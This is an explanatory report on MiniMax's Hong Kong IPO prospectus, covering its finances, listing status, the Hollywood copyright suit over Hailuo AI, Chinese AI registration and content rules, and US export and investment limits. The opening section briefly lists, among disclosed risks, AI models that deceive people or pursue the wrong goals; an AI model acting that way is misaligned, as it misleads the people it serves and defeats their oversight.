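# MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO Prospectus and Its AI Risk Disclosures

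## The listing and the documents behind it

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that builds foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that developers can use as the basis for many products. Its best-known products are Hailuo AI, which generates video and images, and two companion apps, Talkie (overseas) and Xingye (in China), in which users talk with AI characters. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, just over four years after its founding. According to Liu (2025), in *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, no AI company had gone from founding to listing so quickly.

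A company that offers shares to the public in Hong Kong has to describe the risks it considers material. AI developers mostly write about the dangers of their models in policies and research papers they choose to publish, but securities law required MiniMax to address the subject in its prospectus. The risks it lists include copyright claims, regulation, harm to users, and models that deceive people or pursue the wrong goals. How much an investor could learn from that list depends partly on MiniMax's business and partly on the kind of document the list appears in.

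### The company in figures

MiniMax divides its revenue into two streams. The first, "AI-native products", comes from its own apps, which include Hailuo AI, Talkie, Xingye, an AI agent and a speech generator. The second comes from enterprise services, chiefly an "Open Platform" through which other firms pay to use MiniMax's models in their software. The figures below come from the prospectus summary, except for revenue by country, which comes from the financial chapter.

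| | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (US$ million) | 3.5 | 30.5 | 53.4 |
| Net loss (US$ million) | 269.2 | 465.2 | 512.0 |
| Adjusted net loss (US$ million) | 89.1 | 244.2 | 186.3 |
| AI-native products, share of revenue | 21.9% | 71.4% | 71.1% |
| – Talkie and Xingye | 21.9% | 63.7% | 35.1% |
| – Hailuo AI | none | 7.7% | 32.6% |
| Enterprise services, share of revenue | 78.1% | 28.6% | 28.9% |
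| Share earned outside mainland China | 19.2% | 69.8% | 73.1% |

Hailuo AI and the companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, together brought in just over two-thirds of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. These products have also had the most visible problems. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued over Hailuo AI in September 2025, and Apple at one point removed Talkie from its App Store. About 60% of the companion apps' revenue came from advertising, which MiniMax records when a user views or clicks on an ad, so this income depends heavily on how much time people spend in the apps. The companion apps averaged 20.1 million monthly active users in that period, out of 27.6 million for the whole company.

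Despite their revenue, the consumer apps earned little gross profit. Their gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the service) was 4.7%, against 69.4% for enterprise services. Enterprise customers therefore supplied US$10.7 million of the company's US$12.5 million gross profit but made up less than a third of its sales.

Of MiniMax's net loss in the first nine months of 2025, US$313.5 million was an accounting charge. Earlier investors held preferred shares that they could redeem, so MiniMax recorded those shares as a debt. As the company's value rose, the debt grew, and MiniMax recorded the increase as a loss. The charge uses no cash and stops at listing, when the preferred shares convert into ordinary ones. The adjusted loss excludes this charge, share-based pay and listing costs. The remaining loss is largely due to research and development, on which MiniMax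 spent US$180.3 million in those nine months, more than three times its revenue.

MiniMax reported US$1,046.2 million in available cash at the end of September 2025, including unused bank credit, and expected to burn US$27.9 million a month. The published draft leaves the resulting number of months blank, but dividing the two figures gives about 37.

### From application to trading

The first public sign of a listing came in July 2025, when Reuters reported that MiniMax might raise HK$4 billion to HK$5 billion at a valuation of around US$4 billion, according to TMTPost's *Chinese AI Firm MiniMax Seeks Up to HK$4.19 Billion* (2025). MiniMax appears to have applied confidentially. Its summary cites the rules of the Technology Enterprises Channel, which the Hong Kong exchange and the market regulator opened in May 2025. The channel lets specialist technology companies file without publishing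 their applications.

On 17 December, MiniMax passed its listing hearing, where the exchange's committee decides whether an application can go ahead. Four days later it published its post-hearing information pack. The prospectus followed on 31 December. The public offer opened that morning and closed at noon on 6 January.

Newspapers tend to call both documents "the prospectus", as Liu did with the pack, but their legal status is very different. The pack is a near-final, partly redacted draft that a company must publish after its hearing to inform the public about itself. It offers nothing for sale, and the redactions keep it from reading like an offer by removing the price, the size of the deal, and even plain words such as "investors". On the opening page of MiniMax's *Post Hearing Information Pack*, the exchange, its parent company and the Securities and Futures Commission, which regulates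 the market, disclaim all responsibility for the contents. MiniMax also warns there that the text is incomplete and may change materially, that the final document may not repeat it, and that nobody should base an investment decision on it.

The prospectus is the final document on which a company offers its shares, and the company must register it with Hong Kong's Registrar of Companies. In its formal notice of the offer, MiniMax told applicants to rely solely on the prospectus. The exchange does not vouch for the contents at this stage either. The directors and others who authorise the prospectus are responsible for what it says. Under Hong Kong law, they can owe compensation to investors who lose money because of an untrue statement in it, and they can be prosecuted. MiniMax's sponsors, the investment banks that had to investigate the company before bringing it to market, were China International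 Capital Corporation and UBS.

### Chapter 18C and "pre-commercial" status

Hong Kong's main board ordinarily requires companies to show a record of profit or some combination of size, revenue and cash flow. MiniMax could not meet any of these tests, so it listed under Chapter 18C of the listing rules, which admits "specialist technology companies" in fields such as AI, where a business can be worth a great deal long before it earns much.

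Chapter 18C classes an applicant as "commercial" if its technology brings in at least HK$250 million of annual revenue, and as "pre-commercial" if it brings in less. Pre-commercial companies face stricter conditions, including longer periods in which founders and early investors may not sell their shares. MiniMax counted as pre-commercial because its 2024 revenue was roughly HK$238 million, about 5% below the threshold. The label is slightly misleading, since the company had 1.77 million paying users in the first nine months of 2025.

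HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* list the stock as MINIMAX-WP, where P marks a pre-commercial company. By July 2026, the company's announcements used the name MINIMAX-W. The missing P implies that the exchange had lifted the pre-commercial status, which fits with 2025 revenue of US$79.0 million, well over the threshold for a commercial company.

MiniMax's stock name still carries a W, which stands for weighted voting rights. Each Class B share has ten votes on most questions, and the chairman, Yan Junjie, holds most of the Class B shares. According to share counts that MiniMax published in July 2026, Yan owned about a quarter of the company before that month's share sale and controlled roughly 71% of the votes. Outside investors who are concerned about the risk factors can sell their shares, but they have little power to make the company address those risks.

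### How to read a risk factor

A risk factor is a passage in a listing document about something that the company thinks could materially harm its business. It warns investors and also protects the company and its directors, since shareholders who lose money to a disclosed risk will find it hard to claim they were misled. That protection gives lawyers a reason to include almost any risk they can think of, because adding one takes little effort and an omission can be very expensive.

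A risk's inclusion in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that management worries about it. An omission can be only somewhat more informative, because a company may also leave out a risk that would embarrass it.

MiniMax opens the risk factors chapter by noting that its risks may never materialise, and it declines to estimate how likely any of them is. Elsewhere in the same set of documents, the directors do give an estimate, calling the chance of a total defeat in the film studios' suit "extremely remote". A company can also meet its duty to disclose a hazard without promising or doing anything to reduce it.

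Readers can judge the risk disclosures a little by their prominence and more by their detail. In the summary, MiniMax names five risks as the most significant: its losses, competition, infringement claims over training data and model outputs, flaws in or misuse of its models, and the cost of research. Two of the five concern what the models learn from and what they do. The copyright passage gives a court, a date and a worst-case sum, so somebody wrote it specifically for this company. Other passages would suit nearly any Chinese business that lists abroad, and those need checking against the numbers.

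On currency risk, MiniMax writes in the risk factors chapter that "Most of our revenue and costs are denominated in Renminbi". Yet its own geographical table shows that mainland China supplied 26.9% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, Singapore 24.3% and the United States 20.4%. Customers abroad can pay in renminbi, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. But for most revenue to be in renminbi, nearly all the revenue from Singapore, for example, would have had to be in renminbi too, which is hard to believe. The sentence would have been true in 2023, when the mainland share was 80.8%. The most likely explanation is that it is stock wording that nobody revised as the business moved overseas.

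The slip matters to an investor who takes the sentence at face value. If MiniMax's costs are mostly in renminbi and its revenue mostly is not, a stronger renminbi reduces its profit margins, which would not happen to a business with both in the same currency.

MiniMax states that it will not update the risk factors chapter after its date, so anything newer has to come from other filings. The main one is the annual report, which must describe the principal risks and uncertainties under Hong Kong's rules. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from April, is the first and reports a full-year loss before tax of US$1.87 billion. MiniMax (2026) had put the adjusted loss at only US$250.9 million in its March results; most of the gap is presumably the same charge on preferred shares, which grew as the listing approached. Between annual reports, the company must announce inside information, meaning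 news likely to move the share price, as it arises. Circulars to shareholders cover narrower matters. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), from August, covers business between the company and related parties and a renewal of the board's power to issue new shares, which is relevant to dilution but has little to do with AI.

### How the market took it

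Despite the warnings, MiniMax sold its shares at the top of the price range. It had offered about 25.4 million shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each, but demand allowed it to enlarge the deal, and it raised US$619 million, according to Yu in *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*. When it launched the offering, the company valued itself at up to HK$50.4 billion and planned to spend around 90% of the proceeds on research and development, according to Liao (2025) in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*.

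Retail investors applied for 1,837 times the shares available to them, according to etnet's *IPO Detail*. The multiple was so high partly because MiniMax had initially set aside only 5% of the offer, about HK$209 million of stock, for the Hong Kong public. Still, an applicant for the minimum lot of 20 shares had less than a 3% chance of getting it. The shares closed up 109% on the first day of trading.

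Six months later MiniMax raised more than three times as much from investors. Its announcement of 10 July, *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026), gives the terms: 35.6 million new shares at HK$268, about 10% below the previous day's close, and HK$6.5 billion of interest-free bonds that holders can convert into shares at HK$335. The company earmarked the share proceeds for computing infrastructure, model research, selling its products abroad and general corporate purposes. MiniMax's *根据一般授权完成配售35,600,000股新A类股份* (2026) confirms that both deals had closed by 16 July. Together they raised about HK$16 billion before costs. The shares had already fallen from HK$1,330, eight times the offer price, according to Now Finance's *00100 MINIMAX-W 個股報價*, and they kept falling. JRJ's *MiniMax跌破发行价，跌幅一度达7.33%* (2026) recorded their drop below the offer price on 22 October, and Eastmoney's *MINIMAX-W(00100)早盘跌超7%*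 (2026) put them at HK$97.40 on 23 November. A new model, M4, then set off a rally that briefly took them to HK$195.80 on 4 December, according to Now Finance's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026). On the morning of 7 December they traded at HK$169, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX-W涨超8%* (2026), HK$4 above the offer price.

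## The Hollywood copyright suit over Hailuo

MiniMax's listing documents tie one AI risk, copyright, to a court case and a sum of money. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery began the case on 16 September 2025, when they filed the 119-page *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) in the federal court for the Central District of California. The plaintiffs are twelve companies from the three groups, including Marvel, Lucasfilm, DC Comics and DreamWorks. They sued MiniMax, the Shanghai company that does business under that name (Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi), and Nanonoble, a Singapore affiliate listed in Apple's App Store as the developer of the Hailuo app.

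### What the studios allege

The studios' main claim is direct infringement, meaning that MiniMax itself made unlawful copies. They allege that it did so when it trained Hailuo AI and does so again whenever the service produces a picture or video of one of their characters.

To show what the service produces, the studios set the results of short prompts beside images of the originals. The one-word prompt "Minions" produced Minions, and "Puss in Boots fencing dramatically on a tavern table" produced DreamWorks' cat. The results often included costumes and accessories that the prompts had not mentioned.

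The evidence on training is less direct. MiniMax has not disclosed the details of its training, so the studios infer from the outputs that it used their films. They say the company downloaded content with web scrapers, cleaned and reformatted the files, and trained the model on them, making new copies along the way. They also argue that the finished model contains copies, since it can reproduce the characters on demand. A model that draws an accurate Minion has almost certainly learned from pictures of Minions, but those pictures could have come from the films, from pirate sites, or from trailers, posters and fan art on the web. Only MiniMax's records are likely to settle which.

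As a fallback, the studios claim secondary infringement, which is liability for infringement that others commit. MiniMax may argue that its subscribers make the copies because they write the prompts. The studios would then seek to hold the company liable on two grounds. Vicarious liability applies to a business that profited from infringement it could have stopped. Contributory liability applies to one that knew about the infringement and encouraged it or materially helped.

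Much of the complaint is about MiniMax's advertising, which is the studios' best evidence that the company encouraged infringement. MiniMax marketed Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Its official YouTube channel carried a compilation with Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Spider-Man, and its Instagram page showed Elsa, Shrek and the Joker. One paid partnership ad on Instagram shows the prompt "Spider-man and Supergirl kissing in the park", the resulting clip and an instruction to download the app.

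Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery also argue that MiniMax could easily have prevented the alleged infringement. Hailuo AI already refuses prompts for violence or nudity, and by default it rewrites users' prompts before generating anything. Competitors block requests for protected characters or screen the results. On 27 August 2025 the studios' lawyers sent MiniMax a letter that listed dozens of characters and demanded that it stop. They sued 20 days later, alleging that MiniMax had given no substantive reply and that infringing videos continued to appear. That was not much time to build a reliable filter, but it was enough to take down a few promotional videos. The letter makes it harder for MiniMax to plead ignorance of anything that happened after it was sent.

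Most earlier copyright suits against AI developers concerned the use of protected works to train language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), which covers the studios' cases against MiniMax and the image generator Midjourney. The studios' focus on outputs helps them counter one defense. A developer can argue that learning from a work is a different use from selling it, but that argument is much weaker for a service that gives customers the character itself.

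### What MiniMax told investors

MiniMax put copyright second in its risk factors chapter, after its losses. It concedes that its training data may include text, video, images and audio "without all required third-party consent". The word "required" limits this concession by leaving open whether the law demands consent at all, and MiniMax notes that the law on training data is still developing.

MiniMax warns that if a court finds infringement, the company might have to pay damages or licence fees, or remove the data and retrain its models. Retraining without a film is the dependable way to remove its influence, because a trained model does not store films as separate files that an engineer could delete. MiniMax calls retraining a "difficult and expensive undertaking" and gives no figure. It also warns that outputs may resemble protected works closely enough to make both the company and its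 users liable, and that customers may then ask MiniMax to cover their losses.

MiniMax's account of the lawsuit in that risk factor is accurate but selective. It says the direct infringement claim concerns videos and images that Hailuo AI created and displayed, but doesn't mention the allegation that the training infringed too. It also omits the advertising and the August letter, the facts most likely to persuade a court that any infringement was wilful and warrants higher damages.

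In a later, more general risk factor on intellectual property, MiniMax says its datasets may "inadvertently" include copyrighted material. It cites the consultancy CIC for the view that its conduct is generally in line with that of its peers. This offers limited reassurance because the same studios are suing one of those peers.

MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported on 25 December that MiniMax denies the studios' allegations. In the prospectus's risk factors chapter, however, the company gives no assurance that its defence will succeed.

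### The US$75 million "worst case"

US copyright law lets an owner choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of actual loss. A court sets them within a fixed range for each infringed work, and the maximum of US$150,000 per work applies only to wilful infringement. MiniMax counts about 500 film and television registrations in the lists of works attached to the studios' complaint, and multiplies that number by the maximum to get US$75 million. It presents this as the worst case "as alleged by the plaintiffs", but the studios' request for relief contains no total.

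If the infringement was not wilful, the maximum falls to US$30,000 per work. The ordinary minimum is US$750.

| Award per work | Total for 500 works | Compared with revenue, Jan–Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US$750 (ordinary minimum) | US$0.4 million | 0.7% |
| US$30,000 (maximum, not wilful) | US$15 million | 28% |
| US$150,000 (maximum, wilful) | US$75 million | 140% |

So a finding of wilfulness could multiply the damages by five, to US$75 million, which MiniMax could still pay. That is nearly all of the US$79.0 million in revenue it reported for 2025, but only about 15% of the US$490 million that, as Liao reported when the offer opened, the company expected to net from its IPO. At its late-2025 rate of spending, MiniMax would use that much cash in less than three months.

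MiniMax would owe the full amount only if it lost on every listed work, the court found all of the infringement wilful, and each award was the maximum. The directors called a total defeat "extremely remote", and they are probably right. But investors have more reason to worry about a partial defeat, and they can infer little about its likelihood from the directors' estimate.

Damages could exceed US$75 million if the studios add works to their lists, which they call "non-exhaustive". Every 100 works they add could cost MiniMax up to another US$15 million. The studios may also fail to match some registrations to any infringement, which would reduce the number of works that count. Statutory damages depend on how many works MiniMax infringed, not how many clips it made of each, so a thousand videos of Shrek would not multiply the award by a thousand.

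An injunction could hurt MiniMax more than damages would. The studios want the court to bar the company from copying their works and from offering Hailuo AI without copyright protection measures. Hailuo AI brought in about US$17.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, close to a third of MiniMax's revenue. A filter that blocks famous characters might be fairly cheap to build, but it would also reduce sales if the studios are right that those characters attract subscribers. Retraining would cost far more. MiniMax mentions injunctive relief in the same sentence as the US$75 million but does not estimate what an injunction would cost. An injunction may also be easier to enforce against a Shanghai company than a damages award, because Hailuo AI reaches American customers through Apple's and Google's app stores and takes their payments through Stripe, and all three are US companies.

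Instead of statutory damages, the studios can choose their actual losses plus MiniMax's profits from the infringement. Those profits are probably small, since Hailuo AI's revenue from the start of 2024 to September 2025 was only about US$20 million. A sum above US$75 million would have to come mostly from the studios' own losses, such as the licence fees that MiniMax never paid. Interest and the studios' legal costs could be added under either option.

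MiniMax acknowledges that other rights holders could also sue, and it warns about the licensing deals that some of them have begun to sign with AI companies. A company that has paid for exclusive rights to a character has good reason to pursue anyone who uses it for free. Such deals also put a market price on characters, which would make it easier for the studios to prove their losses.

### User uploads and claims in China

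A separate risk factor, much of it about Chinese law, covers material that users supply, such as a picture uploaded for Hailuo AI to animate. Under China's Civil Code, an online service that receives a notice of infringement and fails to act in time shares liability with the user for the additional harm. The service also shares liability if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing. This liability is "joint and several", so a copyright owner can collect the whole amount from whichever party can pay, usually the company.

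MiniMax lists three precautions. Users must agree not to supply infringing content, the company blocks users on its blacklists, and it removes material when a rights owner complains, a system known as notice and takedown. The takedown system is meant to qualify MiniMax for a "safe harbour", a rule that protects online services from liability for what their users post.

The company then explains why these precautions may fail. It cannot practically verify who owns everything that users supply. A user's promise may not be enforceable against a third party who sues, and a copyright owner who can't find the user may sue MiniMax instead. The user may then be unable to reimburse the company. Courts may also find the precautions insufficient, and stricter precautions could make the products less attractive.

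All three precautions suit a website that stores other people's files, but Hailuo AI makes new ones, a more basic problem that MiniMax does not raise in this passage. A user who types "Minions" has uploaded nothing for a takedown system to catch. The safe harbour therefore offers little protection against the studios' main claim. The studios also allege that MiniMax left infringing videos on its own promotional pages after receiving their letter. If that is true, the company did not treat its own marketing the way it tells investors it treats users' content.

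MiniMax also faces a copyright claim in China. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, a case file, records a series of legal actions by iQIYI, a Chinese video-streaming platform, against domestic AI start-ups including MiniMax, over both model training and generated content. The claims over training have a basis in China's Interim Measures, the 2023 rules on generative AI, which forbid developers to infringe intellectual property when they process training data. None of the three copyright passages in the risk factors chapter mentions iQIYI, though a small claim might not be material enough to need naming.

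### From the listing to the May 2026 ruling

The suit could have been dismissed before MiniMax's shares began trading. US court rules normally give a plaintiff 90 days to formally deliver the complaint to the defendants. On 19 December 2025, two days before MiniMax published its post-hearing information pack, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. ordered the studios to prove they had done so or justify the delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tells Studios to Serve AI-Copyright Suit or Face Dismissal* (2025). If they did not respond by 29 December, he would dismiss the case, though they could refile it.

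The studios responded that the deadline does not apply to foreign defendants, and said specialists had told them delivery in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months (Levy, 2025, *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*).

Press coverage that week varied by audience. MLex, a news service on regulation, reported on MiniMax's denial in the listing document. Levy covered the delivery dispute for a legal readership and did not mention the listing. Liao, writing for the business press, led with the valuation and the timetable. An investor would have had to combine these reports to learn that the case behind the US$75 million figure was then at risk of dismissal on a technicality.

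The case survived, and on 13 April 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss it. They called it "ironic" that a case about artificial intelligence was "entirely artificial", according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al*. This was probably a criticism of the sample videos, which the studios' own lawyers had generated. AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026) says the defendants raised issues of jurisdiction, the registration of characters and secondary liability.

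MiniMax might also argue that US copyright law generally does not cover copying that takes place entirely abroad. A company that trains its models overseas can argue that the studios have shown no copying in the United States. The studios anticipated this defence in their complaint, alleging that Cloudflare, the American company that delivers Hailuo AI's videos, stores copies on servers near American users. If they can prove this, it would help their claims over the videos Hailuo AI generates, but it would not show that the training took place in the United States.

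Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case on 22 May 2026, a week before the scheduled hearing, going by the date in Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). In *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026), the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World commented that he "had no trouble" reaching the decision. The judge wrote that the studios plausibly allege "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

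According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), the court could hear the claim because Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi had established contact with the United States by applying to register the MiniMax name as a trademark there. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the rest of the court's reasoning. Copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the film it appears in, and the studios had identified dozens that qualified. The lawyers' sample videos made it plausible that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". On secondary infringement, the judge relied on the advertising, which he treated as a deliberate step to induce users to infringe. MiniMax had omitted the allegation about advertising from its risk factor.

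The judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and decide whether they would support a valid claim, so the ruling does not establish that MiniMax infringed anything. But MiniMax lost its cheapest chance to end the case, which makes a defeat or settlement more likely than it looked in December. The studios can now seek evidence about how MiniMax trained Hailuo AI, so the company may have to address in court what its risk factor called only "possible".

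Investors still put about HK$16 billion into MiniMax shares and convertible bonds seven weeks after the ruling. US$75 million is less than 4% of that amount.

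## Chinese AI registration, content rules and US investment limits

MiniMax summarises China's main AI rules, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in the risk factor about copyright in material that users upload. The measures have been in force since August 2023, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks them. They therefore matter to Hailuo AI and Xingye for reasons that have little to do with copyright, which makes this an odd place to summarise them. American rules on chips and investment take up more than two pages of the risk factors chapter.

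### What a public AI service must do in China

China has no single AI law. The law firm HSF Kramer says the country regulates AI through a mix of national plans, rules for particular uses of AI, technical standards and older laws, such as those on data protection. Besides the Interim Measures, MiniMax must follow rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), synthetic media (January 2023) and labelling AI-generated content (September 2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued all of them jointly with other departments.

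The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those that reach the public through another company's software. They exempt research and internal use. A developer with a new public service has to do roughly the following:

1. Gather training data from lawful sources. The data must not infringe intellectual property, and personal information requires consent or another legal basis.
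2. Assess the model's security. A 2024 technical standard sets out how. Among other things, the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought not to answer.
3. Obtain generative AI registration, the clearance for the model itself, through the CAC's provincial office. An app built on a model that already has clearance goes through a lighter procedure.
4. Make an algorithm filing, which records what the algorithm does and how the company has assessed it, within ten working days of starting the service. The company must then display its filing number.
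5. Run the service within the rules. The company has to label its output, offer a complaints channel and keep minors from becoming over-reliant on the service. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

The security assessment, registration and filing apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a test broad enough to cover most public chatbots and video generators. The Interim Measures mention only the assessment and the algorithm filing. Registration developed from the way regulators carry out the assessment. It is more demanding than filing because a company must register a model before opening it to the public, but can file an algorithm that is already running.

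The labelling rules require a mark that people can see or hear, plus hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. A provider may supply a file without the visible or audible mark if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, and if the provider keeps a record. The user must then add a label before publishing the file.

Fines for breaking these rules are small for a company of MiniMax's size, and suspension of a service would cost it far more than any of them. The maximum fine for failing to file an algorithm is RMB100,000 (about US$14,000). The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, allows fines of up to RMB10 million (about US$1.4 million) for the most serious failures to stop banned content. China adopted the amendment in October 2025, but MiniMax's prospectus, dated the day before it took effect, describes only the original 2016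 law.

### MiniMax's own filings

In the business chapter, MiniMax says it has registered three families of models with the CAC's Shanghai office: the older "abab" series, a multimodal abab series and the current "MiniMax" series. It also says it has made the algorithm filings its apps need, carried out the required security assessments and posted its filing numbers on its websites and apps. It doesn't name the apps or give dates in that passage, so an investor has to look elsewhere to confirm the status of Hailuo AI or Xingye.

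MiniMax discloses no past breach of the AI rules. Its directors conclude, based on legal advice, that the company complied with them "in all material respects" from 2022 until shortly before the listing. The sponsors agreed after talking to their own Chinese lawyers. The Maples Group, which also worked on the listing, names Jingtian & Gongcheng as MiniMax's Chinese counsel, but MiniMax attributes the advice on the Interim Measures to a "PRC data legal advisor", which may be a different firm.

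The directors' conclusion is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's concession, in the copyright risk factor, that its training data may lack some required consents. Yet in the business chapter, the company says it trains on "lawfully authorized datasets, and other legally available data". Because the Interim Measures forbid infringement in training, a Chinese ruling that MiniMax's training infringed copyright, for instance in its dispute with iQIYI, could also put it in breach of the AI rules. MiniMax never connects the two risks. Its lawyers could answer that no authority has found a breach and that a minor one would not be "material", but that would be a weaker assurance than the directors' conclusion first appears to give.

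MiniMax's Chinese apps also need an ordinary internet content licence, and foreign investors generally cannot own more than half of a company that holds one. MiniMax's parent, a Cayman Islands company, controlled the licence holder through contracts until June 2025. Since then, the licences have been held by two companies almost wholly owned by the chairman, Yan Junjie. These companies paid MiniMax RMB4.36 million (about US$0.6 million) for two software copyrights and the web addresses hailuoai.com and xingyeai.com.

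MiniMax's apps in China currently operate under licences held by its chairman's companies rather than the listed group. MiniMax says it could easily find another company to provide the same services.

Listing in Hong Kong also spared MiniMax a compulsory cybersecurity review. China requires one when an online platform with personal data on more than a million users lists "abroad". MiniMax exceeds that threshold, but its lawyers advise that Hong Kong does not count as abroad. Regulators can still open a review on their own initiative.

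### Registration in the risk factors

The post-hearing information pack appears to have no separate risk factor for Chinese AI registration. One heading refers to "developing domestic and foreign laws and regulations on AI", but the text beneath it deals with US sanctions, chip exports and investment. The final prospectus keeps this heading, and the text beneath it still doesn't match.

MiniMax may have seen little need for a warning because it already had its clearances. Its exposure is also limited, since only about a quarter of its revenue comes from mainland China and the Interim Measures do not apply to services available only outside the mainland, such as Talkie.

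But a clearance covers the service that regulators examined, and MiniMax changes its models often, releasing M1 in June 2025 and M2 in October. A company has to update its algorithm filing when the details change, and a substantially new model may need a fresh assessment. If a review took several months, Chinese customers would be left with an old model, and a few months matter a great deal in this market. That seems a more realistic risk than an outright ban, and the prospectus could have disclosed it in a sentence or two.

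The press seems to have paid little attention to any of this. Even MLex led its report on the pack with the copyright dispute.

### Banned content and the filters

In a risk factor on the misuse of its products, MiniMax warns investors that the law bans several kinds of online content. Its list covers violent, obscene and otherwise illegal material, defamation, fraud, superstition, and anything that damages the public interest or "the national dignity of certain countries". Chinese internet companies have long used almost the same list in their American listing documents, but they usually write "the national dignity of China". MiniMax's wording makes a specifically Chinese rule sound universal.

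The list also leaves out the most political bans. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids output that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. MiniMax's copyright risk factor omits these rules too, which makes some sense given its subject. Its summary of the Interim Measures starts with respect for intellectual property, which comes third in Article 4. A foreign investor could read both risk factors without learning that MiniMax has to censor political content in China.

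MiniMax enforces the bans by screening user inputs and model outputs with automated tools and human reviewers. To make the models less likely to produce banned content, staff also remove harmful material from the training data. They then review risky samples of a model's early output and label or rewrite them as good and bad examples for further training.

MiniMax tells investors in the risk factor that it "cannot guarantee" that it will catch all banned output in time. According to the business chapter of the prospectus, in November 2025 its filters caught about 96.8% of the material they should have caught across Hailuo AI, Talkie, Xingye and its other apps.

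MiniMax measured this by running a prepared set of prohibited material through its filters. It argues that counting failures in real traffic would be less reliable, since nobody knows how many went unnoticed. That is fair, but the result depends heavily on what the company put in the test. A fixed set of examples may not capture users who reword a request for banned content until it gets through. An average across products can also hide a poor result for one of them. The figure also doesn't measure how much harmless content the filters block, which matters to paying customers.

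The 96.8% is also only slightly above the 95% refusal rate set by the Chinese technical standard. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the system only narrowly meets the standard. Still, publishing any figure is more useful to investors than the usual statement that no filter is perfect.

On labelling, MiniMax says in the risk factor only that some output "may feature our proprietary watermarks". In the business chapter, it says it adds both visible labels and hidden file data, as Chinese law requires. The risk factor's wording may be looser because Chinese labelling rules do not govern everything MiniMax produces for users abroad. A company watermark is not necessarily a label, since a logo can identify who made a video without showing that it was generated by a machine.

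### US export controls

MiniMax trains its models largely on computing power rented from cloud companies, so US limits on chip exports affect it mainly through its suppliers. It warns in a risk factor that it could lose access to important components or technology if the United States placed one of its business partners on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. MiniMax's sanctions lawyers found that the company itself was complying with US export controls and sanctions in all material respects.

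MiniMax's main example is the US decision in April 2025 to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The risk factor omits that US policy had loosened, at least for the moment, by the time of the listing. The US government agreed in the summer to license H20 sales, and on 8 December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

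### The US outbound investment rule

Since 2 January 2025, a US Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or certain AI systems. The rule prohibits some deals. Others are "notifiable", so the investor may go ahead but must report the deal to the Treasury within 30 days. The American investor, not MiniMax, is responsible for complying.

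For AI, the treatment depends partly on how many computing operations a company used to train a system:

| Operations used in training | Treatment of a US investment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ | Outside the rule, unless the system's intended use brings it in |
| More than 10²³, up to 10²⁵ | Notifiable |
| More than 10²⁵ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²⁴, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |

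The rule also bans investment in AI meant for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, however little computing power went into it.

Based on its training compute and the uses of its systems, MiniMax expects purchases of its equity to be notifiable but not prohibited. It does not publish a compute figure. If its assessment is right, none of its models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations when it listed, and at least one had probably been trained with more than 10²³.

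A rough calculation supports this for M2, its leading text model at the time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

M2 has about 230 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion of them for any one token. It would therefore pass the lower threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and the upper one after about 167 trillion. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, a large amount for 2025. If MiniMax had used as many for M2, the total would have been about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the amount that would trigger a prohibition. This estimate excludes later training by trial and error and the video models behind Hailuo AI.

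That margin could disappear quickly. A model trained on the same 36 trillion tokens would reach 10²⁵ operations with about 46 billion active parameters, less than five times as many as M2. MiniMax acknowledges that changes in its technology could trigger the prohibition, but it gives no compute figure, so investors can't judge how close it is to the threshold. This matters more now because the company has since raised more money for computing infrastructure.

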